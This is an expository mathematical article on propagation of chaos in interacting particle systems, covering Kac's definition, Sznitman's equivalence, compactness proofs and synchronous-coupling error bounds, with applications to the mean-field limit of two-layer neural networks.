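# Propagation of chaos in interacting particle systems and mean-field neural networks: the classical limit and quantitative bounds

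## What are the particles, and how does a neural network become one of these systems?

Propagation of chaos is a property of large systems of random objects that influence one another weakly. If N particles start independently and each moves under the average pull of all the others, the pull makes them dependent. When the property holds, this dependence fades as N grows. In the limit, any fixed number of particles move independently, all with the same law, and this law solves an equation for a single particle. The subject began in the theory of gases. Since about 2018 it has also been used to study neural networks, where the particles are the hidden neurons of a wide network and the motion is training.

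### Where the name comes from

"Chaos" here means independence, not the sensitivity to starting conditions that the word usually suggests, though a separate literature on deep networks does use it in that sense. The usage goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, who in the nineteenth century derived an equation for the velocities of the molecules in a gas by assuming that two molecules about to collide have uncorrelated velocities. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos.

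The assumption that molecules are uncorrelated is not literally true. *Introduction to Propagation of Chaos and Mean-Field Systems* (Diez, 2023) gives two reasons: collisions create correlations, and Boltzmann's equation has a direction in time while the mechanics of the molecules is reversible. But the correlations could vanish as the number of molecules grows. David Hilbert included the rigorous passage from atoms to continua in his 1900 list of problems, but the first mathematical definition of chaos came more than half a century later (Chaintron and Diez, 2022, *Propagation of chaos*). In 1956 Mark Kac replaced the mechanical gas with a simpler model, in which pairs of particles collide at random times, and proposed that chaos should be preserved, or propagated, over time. In papers of 1966 and 1967, Henry McKean extended the idea to particles that exert small forces on one another and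 also receive independent random kicks. McKean's version is the closest to neural networks.

### The particle system and its limit

Let $X^1_t,\dots,X^N_t$ be the positions of N particles in d-dimensional space at time t. They move according to

$$dX^i_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N b(X^i_t,X^j_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t .$$

The function b(x,y) is the velocity that a particle at y imparts to a particle at x, and the drift of particle i is the average of these velocities over the whole system. The $B^i$ are independent Brownian motions, one per particle, so over a short time dt each particle also receives a Gaussian displacement with variance 2dt in every coordinate. The √2 is a convention that simplifies a later formula. The factor 1/N makes the interaction weak, since one particle changes another's velocity only by an amount of order 1/N, while the total drift stays of order one. Many models have this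 form, including the Kuramoto model of synchronization, where the particles are N coupled oscillators with phases on a circle and b(x,y) is a constant times sin(y−x).

The drift does not depend on which particle sits where, only on how many sit where. The empirical measure

$$\mu^N_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\delta_{X^j_t},$$

which puts mass 1/N on each particle's position, holds exactly that information, and the drift of a particle at x is the integral $\int b(x,y)\,\mu^N_t(dy)$. Now suppose that for large N the empirical measure settles down to a law $\mu_t$ that is no longer random, as the law of large numbers would give for independent particles. Replacing one by the other leaves an equation for a single particle, the McKean–Vlasov equation:

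$$dX_t=\int b(X_t,y)\,\mu_t(dy)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t,\qquad \mu_t=\text{the law of }X_t .$$

The equation is circular because the particle's drift depends on the particle's own law. To solve it, we guess a family of laws $\mu_t$, solve the resulting ordinary stochastic differential equation, and require the solution to have the guessed laws. Diez states that exactly one solution exists on any finite time interval if the drift is bounded and Lipschitz in both position and law (small changes in either produce proportionally small changes in the drift).

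If $\mu_t$ has a density $\rho_t$, the density solves a Fokker–Planck equation, a partial differential equation for how probability mass moves:

$$\partial_t\rho_t(x)=-\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t(x)\int b(x,y)\,\rho_t(y)\,dy\Big)+\Delta\rho_t(x).$$

The first term carries mass along the drift, and the Laplacian Δ spreads it out. The equation is nonlinear because the density appears twice in the first term. The limit replaces the linear equation for the joint law of all N particles, which has Nd variables, with a nonlinear equation in d variables. Funaki's *A Certain Class of Diffusion Processes Associated with Nonlinear Parabolic Equations* treats a more general form of McKean's equation, where the strength of the noise, like the drift, may depend on the whole density.

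The case b(x,y) = y − x in one dimension, with all particles starting as independent standard normal variables, can be solved by hand. Each particle drifts towards the average of the system. In the limit N → ∞ the average is always zero and the equation becomes $dX_t=-X_t\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t$. The standard normal law is stationary for this equation, so the limiting particles remain independent standard normals. With N finite, the average moves as a slow Brownian motion with variance (1+2t)/N, and all the particles follow it. Each particle then has variance 1+2t/N, and each pair has covariance 2t/N, which is 0.01 for 100 particles at time ½. The interaction correlates the particles, but at any fixed time the correlation vanishes as N grows.

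All pairs in this example have the same covariance because the rule treats all particles alike. Under any such rule, if the particles start independently from one law, relabelling them doesn't change their joint law at any later time. This property, called exchangeability, is weaker than independence, since the particles here are exchangeable but have pairwise covariance 2t/N. Exchangeability implies that the joint law of k particles, called the k-particle marginal, is the same whichever k one picks, and that the one-particle marginal is the expected value of the empirical measure. Chaos is formally defined by how these marginals behave as N grows with k fixed.

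### The network as a particle system

From here on x is an input to a network and y its label. A two-layer network with N hidden neurons computes

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and $w_i$ is the weight vector of neuron i. The weight vector is the particle. In Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, the particle may also carry the neuron's output weight and offset, which raises its dimension by two and leaves the argument as it was. The output is an average over neurons, so it too is an integral against the empirical measure: $f(x)=\int\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\mu^N(dw)$.

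Train this network on the squared loss $\mathbb E[(f(x)-y)^2]$, with the expectation over the data. The gradient with respect to one weight vector is

$$\frac2N\,\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-y)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

It carries a factor 1/N, because one neuron among N barely affects the output. With an ordinary learning rate a wide network would therefore hardly move in a single step. Mei and colleagues drop the 1/N from the update, which amounts to a learning rate proportional to N. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, keep it and count N steps as one unit of time. Either way each neuron has a velocity of order one. In the limit of small steps, and without the factor 2, which only sets the speed of the clock, that velocity is

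$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x))\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

The other neurons enter this formula only through f(x), hence only through the empirical measure. To see the pairwise form, substitute the sum for f(x) and multiply out. The result, in the notation of Glasgow and Bruna (2026), *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, is

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N b(w_i,w_j),\qquad b(w,w')=\nabla F(w)-\nabla_w K(w,w'),$$

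with $F(w)=\mathbb E[y\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]$ and $K(w,w')=\mathbb E[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w'\cdot x)]$. This is the particle system from before with the noise switched off. F measures how well a neuron's output matches the label, and training moves each neuron uphill on it. K measures the overlap between the outputs of two neurons, and the minus sign moves them so as to reduce it, which discourages duplicates. A physicist would call −F a one-particle potential and K a two-particle potential, and the review by Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, describes wide networks in these terms.

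As a check, take linear neurons, σ(u) = u, with inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normals and labels y = c·x for a fixed vector c. Then F(w) = c·w and K(w,w′) = w·w′, so every neuron has the same velocity, c minus the average weight vector. The neurons keep their relative positions while their average converges to c.

In practice the training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the expectation from one example or a small batch at each step. This is a source of randomness, but it is not the noise $B^i$ of the particle system, because all the neurons use the same batch in the same step. It averages out as the step size shrinks. What remains is a deterministic flow, and the limiting law of the weights solves the Fokker–Planck equation without its Laplacian:

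$$\partial_t\rho_t=-\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t(w)\int b(w,w')\,\rho_t(dw')\Big).$$

In the limit, the only randomness is the initial draw of the weights. A neuron's starting point determines its whole path, so the neurons' paths are independent whenever their starting points are. The Laplacian reappears if the algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise to each neuron's update at a strength that does not depend on N, as in the noisy variant that Mei and colleagues also analyze.

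The limit is appealing partly because the loss is convex as a function of the distribution of weights, though not as a function of the N weight vectors. This is because f is linear in the distribution and the square is convex. Mei and colleagues use the gas analogy to explain why descent can still stall. Particles move continuously, so mass cannot jump from one region of weight space to another, and descent under this restriction can stall where unrestricted descent would not.

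The pairwise form is special to the squared loss. Its derivative is linear in f(x), so the average over neurons comes out in front. Take instead the logistic loss log(1+exp(−y f(x))), with labels y = ±1. The same steps give

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{y}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}}\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\Big],$$

where the average over neurons sits inside an exponential. In general no function b(w,w′) has this as its average. The velocity is still a function of the neuron's own position and of the empirical measure, so one writes b(w,μ) for a general dependence on the measure, and the McKean–Vlasov equation makes sense as before. Mei and colleagues derive the limit for general losses only heuristically and leave the proof to later work. The distinction matters when reading theorems: a result that assumes pairwise interaction covers regression with squared loss and says nothing, as it stands,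 about a classifier with logistic loss.

The factor 1/N in front of the network also matters. If it is replaced by 1/√N, with the learning rate adjusted to match, each weight vector moves only slightly during training, and the wide network behaves like a linear model around its initial weights. This is the neural tangent kernel regime. Gradient descent can still reach a global optimum there, but Glasgow and Bruna note that the neurons learn no features.

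### How to measure the gap between two laws

To say that the N-particle system is close to its limit, we need a notion of closeness between probability laws. The loosest is weak convergence of $\mu_N$ to μ, which means that the average of φ under $\mu_N$ tends to its average under μ for every bounded continuous function φ. This definition doesn't measure how far $\mu_N$ is from μ at a given N, so it can express a limit but not an error. Three other quantities do measure that distance.

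- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two laws give to the same event.
- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance by which mass must travel to turn one law into the other. This is $W_1$; the version $W_2$ takes the root of the average squared distance.
- Relative entropy, $H(\nu|\mu)=\int\log\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\,d\nu$, is zero only if the laws agree. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if ν puts mass where μ has none.

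Suppose a particle can sit at 0 or 1. Under μ each site has probability ½, and under ν the site 1 has probability 0.6. The total variation distance is 0.1. $W_1$ is also 0.1, because turning μ into ν means moving a tenth of the mass over distance 1. The relative entropy of ν with respect to μ is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, about 0.0201. If the second site moves from 1 to 0.01, $W_1$ falls to 0.001, but total variation and relative entropy stay the same because they don't depend on the distance between the sites.

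Pinsker's inequality connects two of these quantities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 H(\nu|\mu)} .$$

In the example the inequality is 0.1 ≤ 0.1003, which is nearly an equality. (Some texts, including Diez, use a total variation norm twice as large, which changes the constant.) The inequality is useful because relative entropy is often easier to compute or bound than total variation. For the particles that drift towards their average, with N = 100 and t = ½, the relative entropy of the joint law of two particles with respect to the law of two independent standard normals is about 0.0001. The probabilities of any event under these two laws therefore differ by at most about 0.007. The $W_2$ distance between the laws is about 0.01.

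For networks trained without noise, the Wasserstein distance is usually the best choice. The empirical measure of N neurons sits on at most N points, and a law with a density gives those points probability zero. The total variation distance between the two is therefore 1 for every N, and the relative entropy of the empirical measure is infinite, however well the network tracks its limit. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem and also controls the network's output. By a dual formula that Descours and Lacour recall, $W_1(\mu,\nu)$ is the largest difference between the averages of g under μ and ν, over all functions g with slope at most one. So if σ(w·x) changes with w at a rate of at most L, the outputs of two networks at the input x differ by at most L times the $W_1$ distance between their weight distributions.

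The converse fails. In the linear example, the output depends only on the average weight vector, so two clouds of neurons with the same average compute the same function, however far apart they are in Wasserstein distance. A network's output can therefore be much closer to its limit than its individual neurons are to theirs.

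## What does propagation of chaos mean in its classical form?

In its classical form, propagation of chaos is a limit theorem in which the size k of a group of particles and the time t stay fixed as the total number of particles N goes to infinity. The theorem depends on Kac's definition of a chaotic sequence of laws, which does not involve time.

### Kac's definition

For each N, let the particles $X^1,\dots,X^N$ have an exchangeable joint law, and let μ be a law for one particle. The sequence of joint laws is μ-chaotic if

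$$\mathbb E\big[\varphi_1(X^1)\cdots\varphi_k(X^k)\big]\longrightarrow\prod_{i=1}^k\int\varphi_i\,d\mu\qquad\text{as }N\to\infty$$

for every fixed k and all bounded continuous functions $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_k$. For independent particles with law μ, the two sides are equal at every N. Gottlieb (2018), in *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*, shows that the condition amounts to weak convergence of every k-particle marginal to $\mu^{\otimes k}$, the law of k independent particles that each have law μ. Some authors call this the Boltzmann property.

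Kac's gas shows why marginals matter. Each of N particles has a one-dimensional velocity, and each collision rotates the velocities (v, w) of a randomly chosen pair by a uniformly random angle, which preserves v² + w². Let λ be the rate at which any one particle collides, $f^1$ the density of one velocity and $f^2$ the joint density of two. For every finite N,

$$\partial_t f^1(v)=\lambda\Big[\frac1{2\pi}\int_{\mathbb R}\int_0^{2\pi}f^2(v\cos\theta-w\sin\theta,\;v\sin\theta+w\cos\theta)\,d\theta\,dw-f^1(v)\Big].$$

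This equation can't be solved by itself because the pair density $f^2$ appears on the right-hand side. If $f^2$ is a product of two copies of $f^1$, the equation involves only $f^1$ and becomes Kac's analogue of the Boltzmann equation. This product form is Boltzmann's assumption of molecular chaos. Kac proved that if the velocities are independent initially, the product form holds at later times in the limit N → ∞.

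That step needs a proof because chaoticity describes a sequence of laws at a single time. *The Entropic journey of Kac's Model* (2023) notes that such properties "involve no evolution".

### The propagation statement

A system propagates chaos if, whenever its laws at time 0 are $\mu_0$-chaotic, its laws at every fixed time t > 0 are $\mu_t$-chaotic, where $\mu_t$ solves the limiting equation from $\mu_0$. Lacker (2021), in *Hierarchies, Entropy, and Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Diffusions*, writes it as an implication between marginals. With $P^{k,N}_t$ for the joint law of k particles out of N at time t,

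$$P^{k,N}_0\to\mu_0^{\otimes k}\ \text{ for every }k\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P^{k,N}_t\to\mu_t^{\otimes k}\ \text{ for every }k\text{ and }t>0 .$$

Some authors require the conclusion to hold only when the particles start exactly independent. Gottlieb shows that the two requirements differ, using a system whose particles sit at 0 or 1. If all the particles are at 0, they stay there. Otherwise they all jump to 1 at once. If the particles start independently, each at 1 with probability $p > 0$, the chance that all are at 0 is $(1-p)^N$. This tends to 0 as $N$ grows, so in the limit every particle ends at 1. If $p = 0$, every particle stays at 0. Both outcomes are chaotic, so the weaker requirement holds.

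Suppose one randomly chosen particle starts at 1 and the rest start at 0. A group of k particles contains the odd one with probability k/N, so this start is chaotic and has the same limit as starting with all particles at 0. However, every particle then jumps to 1. If a fair coin decides whether one particle starts at 1, the start is still chaotic, but afterwards the particles are all at 0 or all at 1 with equal probability, so their distribution is no longer chaotic.

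Gottlieb's main theorem is that, for Markov systems that treat all particles alike, the stronger requirement holds exactly when two conditions are met. Deterministic starting configurations whose empirical measures converge to $\mu_0$ must lead to chaos at time t, and the limit $\mu_t$ must depend continuously on $\mu_0$. The toy system fails the continuity condition because its outcome jumps as p reaches 0. For neural networks the weaker requirement is usually enough, because training normally starts from independent random weights.

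The choice of allowed initial distributions also matters for real gases. Gottlieb points out that hard spheres, which collide deterministically, do not propagate chaos in Kac's sense. Oscar Lanford's 1975 theorem derives Boltzmann's equation from them, but it requires initial densities that converge uniformly on bounded regions and satisfy growth bounds, and it holds only for times on the order of a molecule's average time between collisions. Over that time the densities remain chaotic, but typically in a weaker sense than at the start. This weakening allows an irreversible equation to follow from reversible mechanics.

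### Sznitman's equivalence

Chaos concerns a few particles, while the mean-field limit concerns the empirical measure of all of them. For exchangeable particles the two are equivalent. Gottlieb credits the result to Alain-Sol Sznitman and Hiroshi Tanaka, and authors usually cite it as Proposition 2.2 of Sznitman's lecture notes. These three statements are equivalent:

- the joint laws are μ-chaotic;
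- the two-particle marginal converges weakly to μ⊗μ;
- the empirical measure $\mu^N$ converges to μ in probability.

The first statement contains the second as the case k = 2. To get from the second to the third, take a bounded continuous function φ and write m for its average under μ. Expanding a square and using exchangeability gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varphi(X^i)-m\Big)^2\Big]=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\big[(\varphi(X^1)-m)^2\big]+\frac{N-1}N\,\mathbb E\big[(\varphi(X^1)-m)(\varphi(X^2)-m)\big].$$

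The N diagonal terms of the square all have the same expectation, and so do the N(N−1) off-diagonal ones. The first term on the right tends to zero because φ is bounded, and the second converges to $(\int(\varphi-m)\,d\mu)^2$, which is zero. So the average of φ over the particles converges to its average under μ. This holds for every φ, and a countable family of such functions suffices to determine weak convergence, so $\mu^N$ converges to μ.

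It remains to recover all the marginals from the empirical measure. Scale the functions so that $|\varphi_i|\le1$. By exchangeability, $\mathbb E[\varphi_1(X^1)\cdots\varphi_k(X^k)]$ does not depend on which k particles one picks. It therefore equals the expected value of the product over k particles drawn at random from the N without replacement. The product of the k averages $\int\varphi_i\,d\mu^N$ corresponds to drawing with replacement. The two ways of drawing differ only if some particle comes up twice, which has probability at most k(k−1)/(2N). Hence

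$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[\varphi_1(X^1)\cdots\varphi_k(X^k)\big]-\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^k\int\varphi_i\,d\mu^N\Big]\Big|\le\frac{k(k-1)}N .$$

As $N$ grows, the right side vanishes. Since $\mu^N$ converges to $\mu$, the product of averages converges to the product of the integrals $\int\varphi_i\,d\mu$, which proves chaos for every $k$.

The proof fails without exchangeability. If odd-numbered particles are always at 0 and even-numbered ones at 1, the empirical measure converges to the law of a fair coin, but particle 1 is always at 0.

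If pairs of particles become independent as N grows, so do groups of any fixed size, even though pairwise independence does not usually imply independence. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses are recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a third number is 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ. Any two of the three numbers are independent, but they determine the third. Exchangeability rules out such dependence within groups of fixed size as N grows, but all N particles together can remain dependent. If N fair coin tosses are conditioned to have an even sum, any N−1 of them are exactly independent, so the sequence is chaotic. Yet the joint law of all N is at total variation distance ½ from that of independent tosses, for every N.

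### One coin for every particle

The condition for k = 1 does not by itself imply chaos. For example, if every particle takes the result, 0 or 1, of the same fair coin toss, then each particle has exactly the law of a fair coin for every N. But any two particles always agree, so the pair takes only the values (0,0) and (1,1), whereas an independent pair would take all four possible values. The empirical measure is a point mass at 0 or a point mass at 1, each with probability ½. In the variance formula above, with φ(x) = x and m = ½, the first term is 1/(4N) and the second is (N−1)/(4N), so their sum is ¼ for every N.

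The empirical measure converges here, but to a random limit. Graham's *chaoticity for multiclass systems and exchangeability within classes* states that, in general, an exchangeable system converges in law exactly when its empirical measures do, and that their limit may be random. The system is chaotic when that limit is deterministic.

The coin example can occur in a neural network. Suppose all N neurons start with the same weight vector w, drawn from the initial law. Each neuron then has the right law, but the network outputs σ(w·x) at every width, whereas a wide network with independent neurons would output something close to the average of σ(w·x) over that law. Averaging the outputs of many networks with shared weights, each with its own draw of w, gives the right function at initialization, though no single one of them computes it. Gradient descent keeps the neurons identical because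 their gradients are identical.

### A chaotic sequence with dependent particles

Independent particles are a trivial example of chaos. A more interesting example is a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, with each coordinate as a particle. The coordinates are dependent because their squares must add up to N. *Cumulants, their evolution hierarchies, and how to use them to control chaos* (Lukkarinen, 2026) explains that this law is also the stationary state of Kac's gas, where collisions preserve the sum of the squared velocities, so the velocity vector stays on its sphere.

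The sequence is chaotic, and its limit is the standard normal law. To see this, take independent standard normal variables $G_1,\dots,G_N$ and divide each by

$$R=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_j G_j^2}.$$

Let $G_1,\dots,G_N$ be independent standard Gaussians, and divide the vector $(G_1,\dots,G_N)$ by $R = \big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N G_i^2\big)^{1/2}$. The resulting vector has length √N and no preferred direction, so it is uniform on the sphere. By the law of large numbers, R tends to 1, so the first k coordinates converge to $G_1,\dots,G_k$. For finite N the coordinates are weakly dependent. Any two are uncorrelated, and their squares have covariance −2/(N+2), about −0.02 for N = 100. *On Kac's Chaos and Related Problems* (Hauray and Mischler, 2014) also bounds the Wasserstein distance between the law of the first k coordinates and that of k independent standard Gaussians. For pairs, this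 distance is at most a constant divided by N.

N independent normals, however, land on the sphere with probability zero, so the joint law of all N is at total variation distance 1 from the uniform law on the sphere, and the relative entropy of the uniform law with respect to it is infinite. This is compatible with chaos because the definition involves only groups of fixed size. Hauray and Mischler study stronger notions that involve the whole system. One of them, entropy chaos, requires the entropy per particle to converge to the entropy of the limit law. It implies Kac's chaos, and the converse holds if the particles have bounded moments of some order above 2 and a bounded Fisher information, which measures how sharply the joint density varies.

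### Single times and whole paths

So far a particle has been a position at one time. Kac's definition also applies without change when a particle is a whole path, a random function of time. Chaos of paths implies chaos at each time, because the position at time t is a continuous function of the path, but the converse is false.

N points start at independent, uniform positions on a circle, and a single coin toss decides whether they all stand still or all rotate at the same speed. At any given time the positions are independent and uniform whatever the coin showed, so the laws at that time are chaotic. The paths are not chaotic, because any two particles either both move or both stand still. The empirical measure of the positions converges to the uniform law simultaneously at all times, while the empirical measure of the paths has a random limit that depends on the coin. Chaintron and Diez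 use separate notation for the empirical measure of the positions as it evolves in time and the empirical measure of the paths.

The distinction matters for any question about more than one time, such as how far a neuron has moved since initialization. Many theorems cover paths. *Derivation of mean-field equations for stochastic particle systems* (2017) treats particles that hop between sites and follows the number of particles on each site. As the number of sites grows, the histories of any fixed number of these counts converge to independent processes with one common law. In general, extending a result from single times to paths requires some extra control. In *A criterion for proving entropy chaos on path space*, Borasi, De Vecchi and Ugolini (2026) prove a strong form of entropy chaos for paths, assuming a suitable bound on the relative entropy of the particle system with respect to Brownian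 motion, convergence of the drifts and of the densities at fixed times, and a regularity condition on the limiting drift.

### Generation of chaos

Propagation of chaos means that a system that starts with chaos keeps it over time. This does not imply generation of chaos, in which a system that starts without chaos acquires it.

Suppose the particles from the first section that drift towards their average, $b(x,y)=y-x$, all start at one common position Z, drawn from the standard normal law. Their average begins at Z and afterwards moves only by a Brownian motion of variance 2t/N. For large N the particles spread out around Z and stay centred there, so the covariance between two of them remains close to 1 at any fixed time. This system therefore propagates chaos but does not generate it. Adding a second drift, −x, pulls every particle towards the origin. The average then decays like $e^{-t}Z$,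 up to a small fluctuation, and as N → ∞ the covariance between two particles tends to $e^{-2t}$, so the initial dependence disappears exponentially fast.

Miannay (2026) proves a general version in *Entropic Propagation and Generation of Chaos for McKean-Vlasov Diffusions with Polynomial Growth*. The particles feel a strongly convex confining potential and attract or repel one another through a second potential, whose lack of convexity the first must outweigh. With $P^N_t$ for the joint law of all N particles,

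$$W_2^2\big(P^N_t,\mu_t^{\otimes N}\big)\le 2e^{-2\beta t}\,W_2^2\big(P^N_0,\mu_0^{\otimes N}\big)+C,$$

where β > 0 depends on the convexity of the potentials, and C depends on neither N nor t. The squared distance adds up over the N particles, so it may start at order N, and C amounts to an error of C/N per particle. In the example with the extra drift, β = 1, which matches the exact decay $e^{-2t}$. If the particles start independently with law $\mu_0$, the first term is zero and the bound becomes a statement about propagation. *Modulated logarithmic Sobolev inequalities and generation of chaos* (2023) contains an estimate with the same double use for singular interactions.

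In Kac's gas, random collisions generate chaos without a confining force. Lukkarinen measures dependence by joint cumulants of the particles' energies, which extend covariance to more than two variables and vanish if one of the variables is independent of the others. The starting law can be essentially any exchangeable law on the sphere. For cumulants of order n, the bound is a constant times $(N^{n-1}e^{-t/4}+1)$, where t is measured in units of the average time between one particle's collisions. After a time of about 4(n−1) log N, the starting state no longer matters in this bound. For covariances (n = 2) among 1,000 particles, that is about 28 collisions per particle.

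Without noise in training, a network with N copies of one neuron never becomes chaotic, because the copies always move together.

### Proofs by compactness

A classical way to prove propagation of chaos is to show that the empirical measure converges, without estimating its distance from the limit. *Convergence of multi-class systems of fixed possibly infinite sizes* (2009) attributes the use of this technique for exchangeable systems to Sznitman. It works with the empirical measure of the paths.

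The proof first shows that the laws of the empirical measures are tight. Because the particles are exchangeable, it is enough to show that for every ε > 0, some compact set of paths contains the path of a single particle with probability at least 1 − ε, with the same set working for all N. Prohorov's theorem then implies that every subsequence of the empirical measures has a further subsequence that converges in law, possibly to a random limit.

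Next one identifies the possible limits. For a law Q on paths, with $Q_r$ its law at time r, define

$$F(Q)=\int g(x)\Big[\varphi(x_t)-\varphi(x_s)-\int_s^t\big(b(x_r,Q_r)\cdot\nabla\varphi(x_r)+\Delta\varphi(x_r)\big)dr\Big]Q(dx),$$

where φ is a smooth test function and g is a continuous function, between −1 and 1, of the path up to time s. The law Q solves the McKean–Vlasov equation if F(Q) = 0 for all such choices. This formulation is called a martingale problem. If one inserts the empirical measure of the paths, Itô's formula, the chain rule for stochastic equations, cancels everything except the noise:

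$$F(\mu^N)=\frac{\sqrt2}N\sum_{i=1}^N g(X^i)\int_s^t\nabla\varphi(X^i_r)\cdot dB^i_r .$$

The N terms are uncorrelated because the Brownian motions are independent, so the mean square of $F(\mu^N)$ is at most $2(t-s)\sup|\nabla\varphi|^2/N$. Every limit therefore satisfies F = 0, provided F is continuous enough to pass to the limit.

The last step is to prove uniqueness. If the McKean–Vlasov equation has only one solution from $\mu_0$, every convergent subsequence has the same non-random limit, so the whole sequence converges to it. Sznitman's equivalence then implies chaos of the paths. Without uniqueness, the limit could be a random choice among several solutions, as in the coin example.

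The compactness method yields no rate, even though the bound on $F(\mu^N)$ is explicit. Uniqueness means that Q must be the solution if F(Q) = 0 for all test functions, but it doesn't bound how far Q can be from the solution when F(Q) is merely small. Similarly, the function $x^{10}$ on [0,1] vanishes only at 0, but it is below 0.01 as far out as x = 0.63. The method lacks a stability estimate, which would bound the distance to the solution by the size of the error in the equation. However, compactness needs little regularity and can work where no such estimate is known.

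### What the limit leaves open

Kac's definition sets no minimum rate of convergence. Suppose that with probability 1/log N all the particles take their value from one shared coin toss, and otherwise each takes its value from its own independent toss. The covariance between two particles is 1/(4 log N), which tends to zero, so the sequence is chaotic. With a million particles, there is still a 7% chance that they all share a single toss. A chaos theorem without a rate therefore does not show how large N must be for a given accuracy.

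The classical limit also gives no guarantee at times that grow with N, because it keeps t fixed while N grows. For the particles that start independently and drift towards their average, the covariance 2t/N equals 1 at time t = N/2, however large N is. Likewise, the limit at each fixed time gives no guarantee for a network that is trained for longer as it gets wider.

The dimension d is also fixed, and the limit has the same form for every d. The error can depend on d, however, because even for independent particles, the Wasserstein distance between the empirical measure and the true law generally shrinks more slowly with the number of particles when d is larger.

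The definition leaves open whether k may grow with N. The approximation can fail at k = N, as it does for the sphere and for the coin tosses with an even sum. In the proof of Sznitman's equivalence, the sampling error k(k−1)/N is small only when k is much smaller than √N, but that restriction comes from the method. Lacker notes that quantitative bounds for interacting diffusions allow any k that grows more slowly than N.

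## How does a stability estimate turn the limit into an error bound?

A stability estimate shows that a small error in the McKean–Vlasov equation leads to only a small distance from its solution. The compactness proof has no such estimate. The particle system satisfies the equation up to a small error because an average over many nearly independent particles is close to the average over their common law. It remains to bound this error and how fast it can grow.

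### Synchronous coupling

The standard proof uses the coupling method from Sznitman's *Topics in propagation of chaos* (1991). Coupling two random systems means building them from the same random inputs, so that we can subtract one from the other. McKean did this in the 1960s with two particle systems of different sizes. Sznitman's version is shorter because it compares the particle system directly with its limit.

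Let each particle feel the average of the others,

$$dX^i_t=\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}b(X^i_t,X^j_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t ,$$

with independent starting points drawn from $\mu_0$. (Including the particle itself in the average would change the drift only by an amount of order 1/N.) Assume that b is Lipschitz in each argument with constant L:

$$|b(x,y)-b(x',y')|\le L|x-x'|+L|y-y'| .$$

Now give each particle a partner $\bar X^i$, which has the same starting point and the same Brownian motion but follows the limit equation:

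$$d\bar X^i_t=\int b(\bar X^i_t,y)\,\mu_t(dy)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t,\qquad \bar X^i_0=X^i_0 .$$

The partners don't interact. Each one depends only on its own starting point and its own noise, so they are exactly independent, and each has law $\mu_t$ at time t. The coupling is synchronous because one Brownian motion drives both members of a pair. *A gradient flow approach of uniform in time propagation of chaos* (2018) describes it as in some sense the cheapest coupling one can think of, since it makes no use of the noise. The noise cancels when one subtracts, and only the drifts are left:

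$$X^i_t-\bar X^i_t=\int_0^t\Big[\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}b(X^i_r,X^j_r)-\int b(\bar X^i_r,y)\,\mu_r(dy)\Big]dr .$$

The proof therefore works just as well for systems without noise.

The bracket compares interacting particles with an integral against the limit law. Adding and subtracting the average of $b$ over the partners, $\frac1{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}b(\bar X^i_r,\bar X^j_r)$, splits it into two differences.

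One is the difference between the drift computed from the particles and the drift computed from their partners. By the Lipschitz condition it is at most

$$L|X^i_r-\bar X^i_r|+\frac L{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}|X^j_r-\bar X^j_r| .$$

Let e(r) be the mean distance between a particle and its partner at time r. It is the same for every pair because the rule treats all particles alike. The expected value of the expression above is then 2L e(r), where one L e(r) comes from the distance between the particle and its partner and the other from the distances between the particles that act on it and their partners.

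The other difference is a sampling error, between an average over N−1 partners and the integral it estimates. The partners are independent of $\bar X^i_r$ and of one another, so with $\bar X^i_r$ fixed, the numbers $b(\bar X^i_r,\bar X^j_r)$ are N−1 independent draws whose mean is the integral. Let s be the standard deviation of one such draw (if it varies with the position of $\bar X^i$ or with time, take the root mean square over positions and the largest value over time). The mean sampling error is then at most $s/\sqrt{N-1}$. This is the only place where N enters. The step requires independent partners, so the ordinary law of large numbers can't be applied directly to the particles, which are not independent.

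Together the two bounds give

$$e(t)\le\int_0^t\Big(2L\,e(r)+\frac s{\sqrt{N-1}}\Big)dr .$$

Grönwall's inequality states that e(t) can't exceed the solution of the corresponding equation, $e'=2Le+s/\sqrt{N-1}$ with e(0) = 0. Solving it gives

$$\mathbb E|X^i_t-\bar X^i_t|\le\frac{s\,(e^{2Lt}-1)}{2L\sqrt{N-1}} .$$

### What the bound is worth in numbers

Take L = s = 1. These happen to be the right values for the particles that drift towards their average, b(x,y) = y − x, started as independent standard normals. For that system one can compute the coupling error exactly. With the average over all N particles, its root mean square is

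$$\sqrt{2(t-1+e^{-t})/N},$$

so the bound can be checked against the truth.

| Time t | Bound, N = 1,000,000 | Actual error in the example | N needed for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0009 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.0015 | 7 million |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 400 million |
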